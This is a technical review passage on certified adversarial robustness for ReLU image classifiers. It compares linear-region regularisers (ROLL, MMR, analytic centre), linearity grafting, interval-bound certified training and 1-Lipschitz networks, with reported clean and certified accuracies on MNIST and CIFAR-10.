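Rescaling weights can reduce the ROLL penalty, but not the MMR penalty. At $R = (2, -0.2)$ in the two-input network, the second unit has $t = -0.2$ and a weight vector of length 1, so its ROLL penalty with $C = 1$ is 1.8. Dividing its incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the scores and all the walls unchanged, but reduces the penalty to $0.01 + 0.98 = 0.99$. The penalty can therefore fall without any region growing.

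On MNIST the regions did grow. The table compares fully connected networks on the 10,000 test images.

| Training | Accuracy | Median $d_B$ in $l_1$ | Median $d_B$ in $l_2$ | Regions containing test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, $C = 0.25$ | 98% | 0.0530 | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, $C = 1$ | 97% | 0.1593 | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

After ordinary training, each test image had its own region. With $C = 1$, some regions contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as a 1 and a 7, although an affine function can still separate them. The median $l_2$ distance of 0.03 is about 50 times the median after ordinary training, but only a tenth of the $l_2$ radius of 0.3 at which Croce and Hein test MNIST networks. ROLL also has no term for the decision boundary. The gradient can be constant but large, so a small step may still change the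 class.

#### Scaling to photographs

The most computationally demanding part of ROLL is computing $V_i$ for every unit. Fixing the activation pattern at $x$ makes every hidden unit an affine function of the input, so this can be done without backpropagation. The resulting linear network takes as inputs a vector of all zeros and, for each of the $d$ pixels, a vector with a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere. A unit's derivative with respect to pixel $k$ is its response to the vector for that pixel minus its response to the zeros. All $d + 1$ passes can run in parallel. On MNIST, a training step took 27 milliseconds this way and 312 with backpropagation.

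For large images, even $d + 1$ copies do not fit in memory. But if ROLL averages over all the units, its first term is a sum of squared partial derivatives, so scaling up the sum over a random sample of pixels gives the right value on average. Sampling 3 of the 784 pixels cut the MNIST step to 3 milliseconds with similar accuracy and distances. An ordinary training step took 1.3 milliseconds.

This made it possible to train an 18-layer residual network on photographs with about 270,000 input values. Calculating $d_B$ required too much computation at that size, so the experiment measured how much the gradient changed between nearby inputs. The median of the average change fell by only 6%, from 777 to 732, and accuracy barely changed. The evidence that ROLL has a large effect comes from small networks.

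### The analytic centre

*Provable Robustness by Geometric Regularization of ReLU Networks* uses all the walls of a region at once, by pulling inputs towards the region's analytic centre. The training inputs are fixed, so in practice the walls move until the input is closer to the centre. Let $s_i(z)$ be the slack of unit $i$, which here means the $l_2$ distance from a point $z$ in the polytope to the unit's hyperplane. The analytic centre is the point that maximises

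$$\sum_{i=1}^N \log s_i(z).$$

The logarithm falls to minus infinity at each wall, so the centre cannot lie on one. The logarithm's derivative is $1/s_i$, so a wall at distance 0.01 has 100 times the influence of one at distance 1. MMR's averaged version instead gives equal weight to the $k_B$ nearest hyperplanes within its target distance, and none to the others.

The analytic centre is usually not the point with the largest $d_B$. In the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,3)$, the largest circle has its centre at $(1,1)$, but the analytic centre is at $(1.33, 1)$:

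| Point | Distances to the three walls | $d_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the largest circle, $(1, 1)$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Analytic centre, $(1.33, 1)$ | 1.33, 1, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Analytic centre with a duplicate unit, $(2, 0.75)$ | 2, 0.75, 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last row, two hidden units share the wall $x_1 = 0$. The duplicate doesn't change the triangle or any value of $d_B$, but the wall now counts twice in the sum, which pushes the analytic centre away from it. Redundant half-spaces also shift the analytic centre without affecting $d_B$. In an extreme case on the interval $[0,1]$, 99 units switch at 0 and one switches at 1. The analytic centre is then at 0.99, which is 0.01 from a wall, while the midpoint is 0.5 from both.

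There is a limit to how bad this can get. At the analytic centre $a$ the derivative of the sum is zero, and since each $s_i$ is affine, it follows that

$$\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{s_i(z)}{s_i(a)} = N \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the polytope.}$$

Let $z$ be the centre of the largest ball in the polytope, and let $\rho$ be its radius. Every $s_i(z)$ is at least $\rho$ and every term is positive, so $\rho/s_i(a) \leq N$ for each unit. Therefore $d_B(a) \geq \rho/N$. For a network with 1,024 units, the guaranteed radius is less than a thousandth of the best possible one.

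Some regions have no analytic centre. In the two-input network, all four quadrants are unbounded, so the sum of logarithms has no maximum. Limits on pixel values solve this for images by bounding every region. Centring an input does not guarantee it a large certified radius, because the polytope around it may be very small.

The paper adds a second term to prevent over-regularisation. A logarithmic penalty needs some such restraint because it keeps decreasing as a boundary moves further away, whereas MMR's hinge levels off.

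### All $l_p$ norms from two

MMR-Universal, the version of MMR that Croce and Hein designed for all $l_p$ norms, enlarges regions in $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ together. The earlier section on MMR gave the $l_p$ radius that follows from the one-region certificates $\rho_1$ and $\rho_\infty$ in these norms. This radius is the smallest possible $l_p$ distance from $x$ to a hyperplane that stays outside both the $l_1$ ball of radius $\rho_1$ and the $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\rho_\infty$ around $x$.

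The hyperplane can be written as $\langle w, \delta\rangle = 1$, where $\delta$ is the step from $x$. Its $l_1$ distance is $1/\max_i|w_i|$ and its $l_\infty$ distance is $1/\sum_i|w_i|$, so no weight can exceed $1/\rho_1$ in size, and the sizes can add up to at most $1/\rho_\infty$. The $l_p$ distance is $1/\|w\|_q$, which is smallest when the weight is concentrated on as few pixels as these limits allow. As many weights as possible then have size $1/\rho_1$, and one more pixel gets the remainder, $\alpha/\rho_1$, where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\rho_1/\rho_\infty$. Substituting these weights into $1/\|w\|_q$ gives the formula.

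In the earlier example with $\rho_1 = 1$ and $\rho_\infty = 0.1$, the worst hyperplane gives equal weight to ten pixels and zero weight to the rest. The certified $l_2$ radius is therefore the same whether the image has 784 pixels or a million.

The argument holds only if the whole convex hull of the two balls lies in one region. If the two balls were safe but spanned several regions, the decision boundary could bend and pass through the hull between the balls.

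The experiments test networks against an attacker who can choose any perturbation from the $l_1$, $l_2$ or $l_\infty$ ball, with radii of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No ball contains another, and on ordinary networks none of the adversarial examples from an $l_1$ attack lay in the $l_\infty$ ball, or vice versa. The table gives robust error on 1,000 test images. Its last column gives the lowest certified error from ten other training methods, including ordinary training.

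| Data | MMR-Universal, attacks | MMR-Universal, certified error | Best other certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.4% | 20.8% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 43.5% | 52.9% | 86.8% |
| Traffic signs | 51.6% | 52.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 64.6% | 98.0% |

On the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the bounds from attacks and proofs are within a percentage point of each other. MMR-Universal's advantage is mainly in how much robustness can be proved. On MNIST, attacks raised the error of a network trained with $l_\infty$ MMR and adversarial examples to only 4.1%, compared with 12.4% for MMR-Universal, but the first network's certified error was 100%. The certificates come from Wong and Kolter's relaxation and from integer programming, not from the formula. The results therefore show that training for large regions in two norms helps verifiers in all three, but not how large a radius the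 formula would certify on these networks.

### A polyhedral envelope

Liu and colleagues objected that one-region certificates are too small, and replaced the exact region with a polytope that can extend across many regions. A linear relaxation over a ball of radius $r$ around the input gives an affine lower bound on the margin $f_c - f_s$ for each rival class $s$. The polyhedral envelope is the set where all these bounds are positive. The network must predict $c$ everywhere in the part of the envelope inside the ball, so that part contains no adversarial examples. The envelope has at most one wall for each rival class, so at most nine for handwritten digits, however many hidden units the network has. The certified radius is the smaller of $r$ and the distance from the input to the nearest wall.

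At $R$ in $l_2$, for $r$ between 0.2 and 2, the relaxation from the previous section bounds the margin at $R + \delta$ below by

$$1.2 - r - \delta_1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.2}{r}\right)\delta_2.$$

The distance to the envelope's wall therefore depends on the ball used to compute it:

| Radius $r$ of the ball | Distance to the envelope's wall | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.5 |
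| 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| 0.6 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 0.7 | 0.407 | 0.407 |

With $r = d_B = 0.2$, the envelope gives the one-region certificate. At $r = 0.6$, a verifier that only accepts or rejects the whole ball would fail, since the lower bound is negative at some points in the ball, but the envelope still certifies a radius of 0.499. There is therefore less need to find the best $r$ by trial and error, although a ball that is much too large loosens the relaxation and reduces the certificate.

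The regulariser penalises short distances from $x$ to the envelope's faces. A hidden unit that can switch inside the ball affects the penalty only by loosening the bounds on the margin. Linear bounds also exist for smooth activation functions, so the method, unlike MMR, works on sigmoid and tanh networks. Liu and colleagues report better guarantees than the leading methods of the time, with very little computational overhead.

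### Penalising unstable units

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019) applies a ReLU-stability loss to the hidden units. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this loss as a regulariser that pushes each unit to stay on or off under the allowed perturbations.

Let $l$ and $u$ be a verifier's lower and upper bounds on a unit's pre-activation throughout the ball. The product $lu$ is negative exactly when the bounds have opposite signs, so $\max(0, -lu)$ is a simple penalty on instability. At $R$, in an $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3, the unit for $x_2$ has $l = -0.5$ and $u = 0.1$, so its penalty is 0.05. The derivative with respect to $u$ is five times as large in magnitude as the one with respect to $l$, so a gradient step mainly lowers $u$ and moves the unit towards staying off, the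 nearer stable state. The unit for $x_1$ ranges from 1.7 to 2.3 and has no penalty.

MMR measures the distance to a deeper unit's hyperplane as if no earlier unit switched. Bounds over the whole ball account for those switches, but if they are loose, a penalty based on them also affects units that never switch. Stability alone does not make predictions correct or robust, so training needs another term for that.

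### Replacing unstable units with linear ones

Chen and colleagues remove walls instead of moving them. They start with an adversarially trained network and replace the ReLUs of selected units with linear functions $at + b$, where $t$ is the pre-activation. They then fine-tune the network, learning a separate $a$ and $b$ for each replaced unit. A linear unit never switches, so it contributes no wall. Pruning a unit is the special case $a = b = 0$.

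In the two-input network, replacing $\max(0, x_2)$ with $x_2/2$ changes the second score to $f_2 = \max(0, x_1) + x_2$. This removes the wall $x_2 = 0$ and raises the one-region $l_2$ certificate from 0.2 to 0.849 at $R$ and from 0.447 to 1 at $P = (1, 0.5)$. But it also changes the classifier, moving the point $(0, 2)$ from class 2 to class 1.

To limit such damage, Chen and colleagues choose units that are often unstable but seem unimportant. They rank units by the number of images on which each is unstable and by importance, measured by the size of the gradient at the unit's output. They select the first units mainly for their instability and give importance more weight as they select more.

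The table shows the effect of replacing half the units. The $l_\infty$ radius is 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for the other datasets. The time limit for α,β-CROWN was 300 seconds per image.

| Network | Unstable units | Images that resist attacks | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 31.3% → 5.9% | 97.1% → 92.7% | 0.1% → 82.3% |
| House numbers, 7 layers | 10.8% → 3.1% | 75.7% → 63.9% | 16.7% → 57.8% |
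| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 15.9% → 5.4% | 62.2% → 58.8% | 37.4% → 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 11-layer residual | 19.9% → 6.0% | 60.1% → 46.1% | 0.8% → 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 17.8% → 4.3% | 68.1% → 47.7% | 1.3% → 39.1% |

Grafting made all five networks easier to attack and much easier to certify. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points on MNIST and by 6 to 23 points on the others. For a wider network with 17 million parameters, the verifier ran out of memory on the ungrafted version but proved 28.3% of the images robust on the grafted one.

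The choice of which units to make linear matters a great deal. Replacing a random half of the units on the MNIST network allowed proofs for only 12% of the images. The trained lines matter less. On the 4-layer CIFAR-10 network, setting the selected units to zero gave 48.4%, compared with 50.4% for trained lines. Most of the benefit there seems to come from choosing the right walls to remove.

Adding the ReLU-stability loss to grafting on the same network raised the share of images proved robust from 50.4% to 51.9%, or 15 more images out of 1,000. The share of unstable units rose slightly instead of falling, from 5.4% to 5.7%. A penalty on large weights gave the same 51.9%, so this small improvement is weak evidence for the stability loss in particular.

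### Grafting by approximation error

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, argue that the number of unstable units matters less than the error each one adds to the relaxation. They score each unit by multiplying the width $u - l$ of its range by the size of its largest weight to the units selected in the next layer. They work backwards through the network and, among the most unstable units, give priority to those with high scores.

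Their theory concerns the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which the output can change inside the ball. They state that replacing an unstable ReLU with a line of slope at most 1 never increases this constant, but this is false for the exact constant. The function $\max(0,t) - \max(0,t)$ is zero everywhere, but replacing its second ReLU with $t/2$ gives it a slope of $1/2$ for positive $t$. With one hidden layer, the claim holds for a common upper bound on the constant that lets every unstable unit have any slope between 0 and 1, because fixing one slope within that range cannot raise the bound.

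The new selection usually helped in experiments. On the 4-layer CIFAR-10 network, it raised the proved share from 48.1% in Han and Kim's rerun of the original method to 51.6%. The share rose from 35.3% to 46.2% on the 7-layer network and from 9.4% to 32.3% on the 17-million-parameter network. On MNIST the new selection did worse. The score may not account for all of the gains. When Han and Kim chose units with the lowest scores instead of the highest, the proved share on the 4-layer network fell only from 52.0% to 51.7%.

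They also propose a slope loss as an alternative to the ReLU-stability loss. The upper line in the relaxation of an unstable unit has slope $u/(u - l)$, which is close to 1 if the unit is nearly always on and close to 0 if it is nearly always off. The slope loss is meant to push this value away from $1/2$ towards either end. In a test on the 7-layer CIFAR-10 network that kept the slopes of the linear units fixed, both the loss and the selection made a difference:

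| Selection of units | ReLU-stability loss | Slope loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 41.3% proved, 6.7% unstable | 45.4% proved, 4.6% unstable |
| Han and Kim | 49.7% proved, 5.8% unstable | 50.6% proved, 2.9% unstable |

At the larger radius of 8/255, the original grafting method proved 4.7% of images robust on the 4-layer network. The new selection raised this to 15.7%, and adding the slope loss raised it to 21.4%.

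Training for a verifier's bounds still makes more images provably robust than grafting does. In Han and Kim's comparison at radius 2/255, the 4-layer network was provably robust on 57.0% and 58.3% of images when trained with two newer methods of this kind, compared with 51.6% for grafting without the slope loss. The newer methods also resisted attacks better, but they took about three hours to train, compared with 39 minutes for grafting. Chen and colleagues had outperformed an older method of this kind by 2.9 percentage points in a fourteenth of the training time.

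### Which methods need the whole ball inside one region?

ROLL's guarantee of a constant gradient and the $l_p$ formula of Croce and Hein apply only inside one region, and the analytic centre is defined by the walls of one region. This restriction is most clearly a drawback in the earlier example, where a hidden unit barely affects the scores but puts a wall only 0.01 from $P$. Methods that enlarge the exact region have to move this wall before they can certify a larger radius.

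The wall has almost no effect on the polyhedral envelope. A penalty on instability still pushes the unit towards stability, because the penalty doesn't account for the unit's effect on the scores. However, a verifier can certify the ball even if the unit stays unstable. Chen and colleagues' grafting method would treat the unit as an ideal candidate because it is unstable and unimportant, and making it linear would remove the wall with almost no loss of accuracy. But Han and Kim's method would give it a low grafting score, because its small outgoing weight means that it adds little error.

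Neither grafting method needs to remove every region boundary. On the 4-layer CIFAR-10 network, 5.4% of the units were still unstable after Chen and colleagues had replaced half of them. A typical ball therefore probably still crossed several boundaries, yet α,β-CROWN proved half of the test images robust.

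## How much test accuracy do these regularisers cost?

Grafting lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 23 percentage points, depending on the network. Croce and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on penalties that enlarge linear regions. They trained the same architectures in several ways and measured clean and robust error.

### Six training methods compared

The comparison covers ordinary training, adversarial training, the robust loss of Wong and Kolter (which minimises a bound from their relaxation), the ReLU-stability loss of Xiao and colleagues, MMR, and MMR with adversarial training. The fully connected network has a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. The convolutional network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 100 units. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues report only convolutional networks, because fully connected ones classify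 its images poorly.

The lower bound on robust error combines PGD, adversarial examples from the integer program and an attack designed for ReLU networks. For the upper bound, an image counts as proved robust if Wong and Kolter's relaxation certifies it or, in $l_\infty$ only, if the integer program does so within 120 seconds. The bounds cover the first 1,000 test images in $l_\infty$ and the full test set in $l_2$. Croce and colleagues had no code for Xiao and colleagues' method, so they copied its published results, which cover full test sets.

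The table gives results for the convolutional networks in $l_\infty$. Each cell shows clean error in percent, with the bounds on robust error in brackets. A single number in brackets means the two bounds are equal.

| Training | MNIST, radius 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Traffic signs, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91 (74.0 to 100) | 9.50 (96.0 to 100) | 7.11 (63.0 to 99.5) | 24.63 (91.0 to 100) |
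| Adversarial | 0.82 (3.0 to 100) | 11.54 (21.5 to 73.0) | 6.84 (29.5 to 81.0) | 27.04 (52.5 to 88.5) |
| Wong and Kolter | 1.26 (4.4) | 21.73 (32.4) | 15.56 (36.1 to 36.6) | 38.91 (46.6 to 48.0) |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1.32 (4.9 to 5.7) | not reported | not reported | 38.88 (50.1 to 54.1) |
| MMR | 1.65 (6.0) | 14.52 (33.2 to 33.6) | 13.31 (49.5 to 49.6) | 34.61 (57.5 to 61.0) |
| MMR and adversarial | 1.19 (3.6) | 14.50 (26.6 to 30.7) | 14.88 (38.3 to 38.4) | 35.38 (47.9 to 54.2) |

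On CIFAR-10, MMR raised clean error from 24.63% to 34.61% and lowered certified error from 100% to 61.0%. Some of the drop in certified error could come from easier verification alone, but robust error itself fell by at least 30 percentage points, because attacks succeeded on 91.0% of the images on the ordinary network. On MNIST, robust error fell from at least 74.0% to 6.0%, while clean error rose by only 0.74 points.

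The convolutional networks trained for $l_2$ robustness gave less favourable results:

| Training | MNIST, radius 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | Traffic signs, 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 (3.1 to 100) | 9.32 (57.1 to 100) | 6.78 (33.3 to 99.2) | 23.31 (47.2 to 100) |
| Adversarial | 0.87 (1.8 to 100) | 8.10 (20.4 to 100) | 8.75 (23.8 to 98.6) | 25.82 (35.8 to 100) |
| Wong and Kolter | 1.11 (2.2 to 6.0) | 13.08 (18.5 to 21.7) | 14.33 (28.7 to 34.7) | 40.24 (43.9 to 49.0) |
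| MMR | 2.57 (5.8 to 11.6) | 12.85 (25.4 to 35.3) | 14.22 (36.2 to 36.9) | 40.92 (50.6 to 57.1) |
| MMR and adversarial | 2.12 (4.6 to 9.7) | 13.42 (26.2 to 39.1) | 15.35 (32.1 to 33.2) | 37.75 (43.9 to 53.3) |

On MNIST, MMR tripled clean error, and attacks succeeded on 5.8% of images, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary network. Attacks also succeeded more often on the traffic signs (36.2% compared with 33.3%). The verifier could prove a much larger share of images robust on both MMR networks, but there is no sign in these results that the networks became harder to attack.

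MMR raised clean error in all 14 combinations of dataset, norm and architecture in the comparison, including those with one hidden layer. The increase was 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points on MNIST, 1.6 to 7.4 on the traffic signs, and 3.5 to 8.6 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 10.0 points in $l_\infty$ and 17.6 in $l_2$.

Adding adversarial training to MMR lowered certified error in 13 of the 14 combinations, and in 10 of those 13 it also lowered clean error.

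### When clean error fell

In a separate $l_2$ experiment on the traffic signs, Croce and colleagues selected regularised networks with about the same clean error as ordinary ones. The MMR network with one hidden layer had a clean error of 11.15%, while the ordinary network had 12.24% (12.27% in another table of the paper). In the main comparison, the MMR network of the same design had a clean error of 14.55%.

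MMR also lowered clean error on MNIST, from 1.59% to 1.51% on a network with one hidden layer, and MMR with adversarial training lowered it from 1.81% to 1.35% on a network with ten. The first difference is eight images out of 10,000, so it could easily be chance. The difference on the traffic signs is about 138 images out of 12,630, which is harder to dismiss, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. With ten hidden layers, however, MMR raised clean error on the traffic signs from about 11.3% to 12.8%.

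Regularisation therefore doesn't always raise clean error, at least for small networks with mild regularisation. Adversarial training alone also lowered clean error in several cases, including from 12.72% to 9.33% on the one-hidden-layer traffic-sign network in $l_\infty$.

### How the settings trade accuracy for robustness

MMR has no single cost in accuracy, because the cost depends on $\lambda$, $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$. At $\lambda = 0$ training is ordinary. As $\lambda$ grows, training accepts a higher cross-entropy in return for a lower penalty. If training found the exact minimum of its objective each time, this exchange could only go one way. Let $C_1$ and $M_1$ be the average cross-entropy and MMR penalty at the minimum for $\lambda_1$, and $C_2$ and $M_2$ those for a larger $\lambda_2$. Each network is optimal for its own $\lambda$, so

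$$C_1 + \lambda_1 M_1 \leq C_2 + \lambda_1 M_2, \qquad C_2 + \lambda_2 M_2 \leq C_1 + \lambda_2 M_1.$$

Adding these inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(M_2 - M_1) \leq 0$, so $M_2 \leq M_1$. The first inequality then gives $C_1 \leq C_2$. A larger $\lambda$ therefore never increases the penalty and never reduces the cross-entropy.

This argument applies to the training loss. Test error can fall while training loss rises, as may have happened on the traffic signs. Real training also does not find exact minima. Too large a $\lambda$ can even make a network less robust, as in the earlier MNIST experiment.

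The gammas set the distance at which the penalty stops. Increasing $\lambda$ therefore soon has little further effect when $\gamma_B$ is small, whereas with a large $\gamma_B$ the penalty still moves region boundaries that are already some distance away.

The two sets of $l_2$ experiments by Croce and colleagues show how much the choice of settings matters. These are clean errors for convolutional networks, before and after MMR training:

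| Data | Networks selected for similar clean error | Networks in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97% → 1.17% | 0.85% → 2.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.86% → 10.30% | 9.32% → 12.85% |
| Traffic signs | 6.73% → 7.40% | 6.78% → 14.22% |

On the traffic signs, the same regulariser on the same architecture lowered test accuracy by either 0.7 or 7.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. The milder setting gave an average certified radius of only 0.09, less than half the radius of 0.2 tested in the main comparison, so quoting either drop in accuracy alone would be misleading.

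### Why single points cannot rank methods

Each trained network is one point on a graph of clean error against certified error. A network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front, the curve of best available trade-offs.

On CIFAR-10 in $l_\infty$, Wong and Kolter's network has a clean error of 38.91% and a certified error of 48.0%. The network trained with MMR and adversarial training has a lower clean error, 35.38%, but a higher certified error, 54.2%, so these results don't show which method is better. A larger $\lambda$ might or might not have reduced the MMR network's certified error to 48.0% while keeping its clean error below 38.91%.

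Most of the seven $l_\infty$ comparisons between these two methods are inconclusive in this way. MMR with adversarial training had lower clean error in all seven but lower certified error in only two, the convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For $l_2$, where the certificates come from the relaxation that Wong and Kolter's training optimises, their networks dominated in four of the seven comparisons.

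Croce and colleagues also tuned MMR more than Wong and Kolter's loss. They used a grid search for MMR, but for Wong and Kolter's loss they either used published models or trained at the same radius as the test. Training with that loss at other radii might have produced models with lower clean error.

Sampling adds further uncertainty in $l_\infty$, where a certified error near 54% on 1,000 test images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, certified error is 54.2% for MMR with adversarial training and 54.1% for the ReLU-stability loss, so the clearer difference is in clean error, which is 3.5 points lower for MMR.

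In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared newer methods by their whole Pareto fronts of clean and certified accuracy. For each method and benchmark, they trained up to 300 networks, using an optimiser that chose each new setting based on the results so far and aimed to improve both accuracies together. They used fast relaxation verifiers to guide the search, then checked a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

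This changed the ranking of some methods. CROWN-IBP, an older method, gained almost 6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 over the best earlier results. At 8/255, all four of the main methods tested contributed to the combined front, including the oldest. Earlier papers had often compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune these settings on the test set. When Kaulen's team tuned on separate validation images instead, every front was worse. Published accuracies in this field are therefore probably somewhat too high, even where the ranking of methods is correct.

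### Certified training since 2019

The leading methods for ReLU networks in $l_\infty$ now train on interval bounds. A loss computed from the resulting lower bounds on the margins is an upper limit on the loss at any perturbation in the ball. Minimising this limit alone, a method known as interval bound propagation (IBP), makes networks easy to verify but costs a lot of clean accuracy. Newer methods combine it with the loss at an adversarial example that an attack has found. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

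$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is adversarial training, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is pure interval training, so $\alpha$ has much the same role as $\lambda$ in MMR. A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins before computing the loss. SABR computes intervals over a smaller box around the adversarial example.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods with the same code base, architecture and verifier. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, added distillation to CC-IBP. The resulting method, CC-Dist, trains a network to keep its internal features close to those of an adversarially trained teacher, while the CC-IBP loss keeps the network verifiable.

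Each cell in the table lists clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with $l_\infty$ perturbations. The first two rows are from Croce and colleagues, the next five from Mao and colleagues and the last two from De Palma.

| Training | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, small network | 61.1 / 53.4 / 52.0 | not tested |
| MMR and adversarial, small network | 64.6 / 52.1 / 45.8 | not tested |
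| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7 / 72.4 / about 0 | 78.7 / 35.9 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.1 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.5 / 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 65.6 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 36.1 / 35.3 |
| STAPS (SABR with a second attack inside the network) | 77.1 / 66.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.5 / 35.1 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 67.7 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 36.0 / 35.4 |
| CC-IBP | 79.8 / 69.0 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 36.1 / 34.9 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 70.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 36.4 / 35.1 |

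At 2/255, CC-Dist has 17 points more clean accuracy than MMR with adversarial training and almost 19 points more certified accuracy. The training method accounts for only part of these gains. All the newer networks use a seven-layer convolutional architecture called CNN7. With ordinary training, CNN7 reaches 91.27% clean accuracy, compared with 75.37% for the 2019 network. Verifiers have also improved. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB and De Palma used OVAL, both of which combine relaxation with branching. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image, five times the limit for the integer program in 2019.

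The loss in percentage points has hardly changed. MMR alone lowered clean accuracy by 10.0 points in 2019, and CC-Dist is 9.7 points below the ordinary CNN7 network of Mao and colleagues. Certified accuracy, meanwhile, has risen from 39.0% to 64.4%. CC-Dist has the larger relative effect on clean error, roughly doubling it from 8.7% to 18.4%, whereas MMR raised it by about two fifths.

CC-Dist has almost 3 points more clean accuracy than MTL-IBP at 2/255, and their certified accuracies differ by no more than the variation between runs. De Palma's figures are averages over six runs, in which CC-Dist improved on his own runs of CC-IBP by 1.8 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues, who did not test CC-Dist, improved SABR by more than one point on both measures through better tuning alone. Ranking CC-Dist against well-tuned older methods would require comparing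 each method's full trade-off curve between clean and certified accuracy.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses a teacher network, and both teacher and student are CNN7s. Recent results are easier to compare with one another than with those from 2019 because they share an architecture.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed since 2021, when Shi and colleagues reported 34.97% for interval training. Every newer method in the table is within about half a point of that. Clean accuracy has risen from 48.9% to 55.2%, but it is still about 36 points below that of ordinary training. The adversarially trained network resists attacks on as many images as MTL-IBP does and has 24 points more clean accuracy, but the verifier certified none of the images tried.

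De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, because networks designed to have limited slopes do better there. He names SortNet as the best of them.

### Networks with limited slopes in $l_2$

In $l_2$, the leading deterministic certificates come from networks whose layers limit how quickly their outputs can change. A 1-Lipschitz network never moves its vector of class scores further than the input moves. The difference $f_c - f_s$ is the inner product of the scores with a vector of length $\sqrt2$, so it changes by at most $\sqrt2$ per unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore at least

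$$\min_{s \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\sqrt2}.$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a certificate takes only one forward pass. It requires no search and has no time limit, so differences between verifiers don't affect comparisons between these networks.

*LipShiFT* (2025) and *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) give these results for CIFAR-10 at $l_2$ radius 36/255, or about 0.141:

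| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SOC, convolutional (2021) | 76.4% | 63.0% |
| LipShiFT, transformer | 71.8% | 63.2% |
| LipShiFT with generated training images | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| BRONet-L | 81.6% | 70.6% |

In 2019, Wong and Kolter's network had 59.8% clean accuracy and 51.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.1. MMR with adversarial training had 62.3% and 46.7%. BRONet-L is about 20 points better on both measures, even though it is certified at a larger radius. At radius 108/255 (about 0.42), it still certifies 42.5% of the images.

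These networks also differ in their training data. Extra images from a generative model raised both of LipShiFT's accuracies by about 2 points, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the architecture.

BRONet-L is probably no longer the best. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) claims state-of-the-art clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 1-Lipschitz network that uses no convolutions. It also reports versions with one to two billion parameters trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, which suggests this approach can scale far beyond the networks used with MMR.

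The $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ results don't give a common ranking, because each network does far better in the norm it was built for. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so an $l_2$ ball contains an $l_\infty$ ball whose radius is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. BRONet-L's $l_2$ certificates at 108/255 therefore guarantee an $l_\infty$ radius of about 1.95/255 for 42.5% of the images. CC-Dist has the same clean accuracy as BRONet-L and certifies 64.4% at 2/255. But CC-Dist's $l_\infty$ certificates alone guarantee an $l_2$ radius of only 2/255, compared with 108/255 for BRONet-L.

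### Do leading methods still use linear regions?

None of these leading methods computes $d_B$ or penalises it during training. De Palma mentions geometric regularisers only as earlier work. The certificate for a 1-Lipschitz network depends on the margin and a global limit on slope, not on the locations of the boundaries between linear regions.

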